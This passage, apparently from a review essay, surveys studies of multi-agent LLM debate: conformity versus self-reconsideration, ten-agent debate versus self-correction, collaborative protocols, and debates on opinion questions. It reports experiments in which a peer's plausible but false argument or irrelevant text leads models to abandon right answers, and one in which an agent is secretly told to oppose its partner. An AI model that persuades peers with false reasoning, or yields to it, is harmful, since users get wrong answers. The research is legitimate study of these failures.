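Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing control in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, and the researchers kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 cases of one agent facing one question. Each agent then answered again in three separate conditions, always starting from its own first answer. It reconsidered alone in the first, saw the other agents' answers in the second, and saw their answers and reasoning in the third.

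Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they saw no other agent's answer, 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the changes in a full debate might therefore have happened without any communication between agents.

To isolate the effect of peers, Hao and colleagues call a change strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and then switched to a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of the 3,277 cases in which the agent had been stable alone, 29.3% met this definition. They put a switch in a further category if it occurred only after the agent read the reasoning. The direction of the flips differs between the groups:

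| Least exposure that changed the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Seeing peers' reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Excluding changes from one wrong answer to another, 62% of the changes agents made when reconsidering alone corrected a wrong answer. The share was 54% for strict conformity and 47% for changes that required reading the reasoning. Changes in this last group made 20 more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but the group is selected, because its agents had kept their answers in both of the milder conditions. Reading the reasoning still raised the average agent's accuracy to 45.9%, compared with 44.5% for seeing only the answers and 42.2% for reconsidering alone.

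The rate of 29.3% probably overstates conformity. Each condition used a single call to a model whose answers can vary even when the request is the same. On another benchmark, identical requests to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of pairs. An agent could keep its answer the first time and change it the next purely by chance, and with only a few plausible options, the new answer would often match a peer's. Wording also matters. When asked again in neutral terms, the model changed 8.8% of its answers, compared with 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

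None of this peer influence improved the group's decision beyond what reconsidering alone had achieved:

| All 4,900 questions | Vote, % correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone where answers differed | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| Seeing peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35 | 7,019 |

The comparison between full debate and reconsidering alone has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so full debate could still be slightly better or slightly worse.

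### Better reasons and more convincing ones

An agent can't adopt the right answer from its peers if none of them has given it. Among agents that consistently gave a wrong answer when working alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and 11.3% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal support for their first answers, including wrong agents only if at least one peer was right, and found that exchange did more good than harm. After seeing only their peers' answers, 33.1% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer, while 24.4% of the right agents switched to a wrong one. Right answers therefore had some advantage beyond the number of agents giving them.

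Numbers still mattered a great deal. In a separate test, the researchers set how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer:

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| One | 14.0 |
| Two | 61.2 |
| Three | 89.2 |

A single peer with the right answer raised accuracy by 8.4 points. Adding a second peer raised it by another 47.2 points, even though that peer gave the same answer.

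Another experiment held the answer fixed and varied what came with it. The researchers assigned a model the right answer and showed it one peer with a wrong one. The peer gave the answer by itself, insisted that it was correct, added general text that didn't address the problem, or gave a plausible but false argument for it:

| Wrong answer adopted (%) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
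| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Answer with insistence | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Answer with irrelevant text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Answer with a false argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce because the researchers chose cases in which GPT-4o had looked easy to sway, which also makes comparing the models unfair to GPT-4o. Within each column, though, a false argument persuaded more often than irrelevant text, so all three models responded to an argument's content even when the argument was false. GPT-4o accepted irrelevant text more readily than a bare answer, and DeepSeek did the opposite.

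Telling agents to think independently doesn't solve the problem unless someone knows which agents to tell. Giving this instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to follow a peer reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to choose agents that were right and at high risk of switching to a wrong answer, accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The gates described earlier have the same difficulty, since they must predict which answers an exchange would improve.

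### Ten copies of a small model, together and alone

In May 2026, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with self-correction over three rounds. Teams of ten copies of a model answered GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with unusually large ones, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics. In the debate, each agent read its nine teammates' reasoning. In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, it received reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of a longer prompt. Every condition ended with a vote:

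| % correct (tokens per problem) | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 (18,240) | 63.2 (13,410) | 61.0 (5,396) |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 (23,816) | 31.3 (21,272) | 48.3 (10,707) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 (17,809) | 40.3 (15,363) | 41.0 (5,335) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 (17,401) | 65.0 (14,067) | 66.7 (6,170) |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 (28,631) | 65.3 (21,729) | 65.3 (12,831) |
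| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 (18,723) | 43.7 (15,500) | 47.7 (7,009) |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons and used less than half the tokens. Except for Llama on MMLU-Hard, the agents also did better with reasoning about other problems than with reasoning about the problem they were solving. The Llama differences weren't significant. Every row except the first is based on 100 questions, and the error margins seem to count three runs of one question as three questions, which would make them too narrow. Ministral's loss of 27.6 points on GSM-Hard is large enough that it would still be significant with wider margins.

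During the debate, Ministral's agents abandoned right answers 70.0% of the time and corrected wrong ones 10.7% of the time. This failure was not conformity. Agents following a majority should have come to agree more, but the average share giving the most common answer was lower after debate (42.3%) than after self-correction (55.2%). The peers' messages seem to have disrupted the model's calculations without leading it to any particular answer.

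Qwen showed the opposite pattern on the same problems. Its agents corrected 18.8% of their wrong answers and changed only 6.9% of their right answers to wrong ones. Agreement rose to 83.5%, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. Most changes were improvements, yet the team did worse than it would have without talking. This can happen if the extra agreement forms around wrong answers that would have lost a more divided vote.

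Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the harm to agents that copy the majority. They report that agents adopt the previous round's most common answer at rates of up to 85.5%, and they define this as abandoning one's own reasoning. But the rate is so close to the overall level of agreement that it may also count agents that had already given the majority's answer, which would be ordinary agreement. Hao and colleagues' test is stricter because it first checks what the agent does alone.

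### A reply about incentives

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that poor results come from the goals agents are given in the usual protocols. An agent in a competitive debate succeeds by convincing a judge, whether or not it is right, while one in a consensus-seeking debate succeeds by agreeing, so it may drop an objection that would have changed the outcome. Their alternative, ColMAD, prompts agents to supply evidence the other has missed, accept correct points and look for weaknesses on both sides.

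They formalise the difference by supposing that a judge starts with some information and updates on the agents' messages. Messages can improve the judge's decision only if they add information about the answer. When agents merely want to win, one stable outcome is that their messages carry no information and the judge learns to ignore them. From this they derive an ordering of the risk of error:

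collaborative ≤ consensus-seeking ≤ no debate = competitive

The ordering is weaker than it looks because the definitions use the worst stable outcome for competitive debate and the best for the other two. They also define collaborative agents as agents that want to provide information about the truth, and prompting an agent to want this doesn't guarantee that it will.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Six pairs of different models looked for errors in another model's responses and were scored on F2, which penalises missed errors more than false alarms. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger agent alone on four of the six pairs. Consensus-seeking debate tended toward the average of the two agents' scores, because the stronger agent often gave up a correct judgment. Only the collaborative protocol beat the stronger agent on average, and with equal token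 budgets it also beat voting.

This contradicts the claim that debate always loses to a vote. But the cooperative aim may not be responsible, because ColMAD also requires agents to quote their evidence and uses software to check that the quotations match the source exactly. That check favours accurate evidence without needing the answer key, and Choi and colleagues found that ordinary debate lacks this kind of push toward the truth.

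### Newer models on questions of opinion

The two studies that compared debate with reconsidering alone only used teams made up of copies of one model. One study used GPT-4o, and the other used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Hao and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on newer models, reconsidering alone changed 11.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers on MMLU-Pro and 74.1% of Qwen3-Plus's. A rate of conformity measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another. Neither study tested mixed teams, so ReConcile's gains from discussion among different models could still appear in a comparison with reconsidering alone.

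*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used much stronger models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three from the GPT-5.6 family. In groups of two or three, they discussed 50 survey questions on politics and society, which have no correct answers. On each turn, an agent received an instruction to be friendly or hostile, or no instruction about tone. It then wrote a reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and stated its current position.

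Tone had a large effect on how often the agents reported strong agreement but little effect on which options they chose. Depending on the team, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Agents in two-member debates switched options in about 4% to 5% of turns, and across all teams, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

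In one exchange, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both completely disagreed with the statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Terra, under a hostile instruction, endorsed Inkling's conclusion but disputed its claims that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and kept its choice. A trigger that compares answers wouldn't have detected this disagreement, because it was about the reasons.

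Qian then secretly instructed one agent to oppose whatever its partner had said. The partners reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of their replies, compared with 25.7% in the original debates, but they changed their choice only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%.

Agents did sometimes make real concessions. When an agent reported strong agreement with a partner's objection, it switched options every time in the GPT-5.6 teams and 55% of the time in the mixed ones, though each figure is based on 20 cases or fewer. In one of these cases, the partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent hadn't considered. Qian suggests that such cases are rare because all the agents have the same prompt and much the same knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools.

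Newer models may still give in to their peers. Hao and colleagues studied only questions on which the copies disagreed, which are the ones a model is least sure of. Qian's questions weren't selected for disagreement, and the agents often agreed from the start. The type of question may also matter, since an agent that keeps its opinion about education may still abandon a correct calculation.

### What a settled disagreement is evidence of

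Most of these agents had no reason to deceive, because unlike greedy negotiators or players of Werewolf, they gained nothing from another agent's mistake. They still led one another to wrong answers by outnumbering those who disagreed, making plausible errors or simply adding more text. The survey distinguishes communication meant to manipulate beliefs from communication meant to resolve conflicts. It leaves out a common case, where cooperative agents stop disagreeing for reasons that have little to do with the evidence.

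To show that an exchange resolved a conflict, a designer has to compare the result with what the same agents would have answered if asked again alone. Agreement isn't enough evidence, because it rose in Qwen's debates even though accuracy was lower than with self-correction. The designer also needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Tests can use a known answer, while a deployed system may be able to rely on checked quotations or a program's output.

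In the same experiments, disagreement identified questions worth reconsidering, but letting the agents read each other's reasoning brought no further net gain. Hao and colleagues asked for second answers only where the first ones differed, on about a fifth of the questions. This raised the accuracy of the group's vote by 1.1 points without any exchange between agents. When the agents also read each other's reasoning, the group correctly answered 107 questions that it had got wrong by reconsidering alone, but it got wrong another 107 that it had previously got right.
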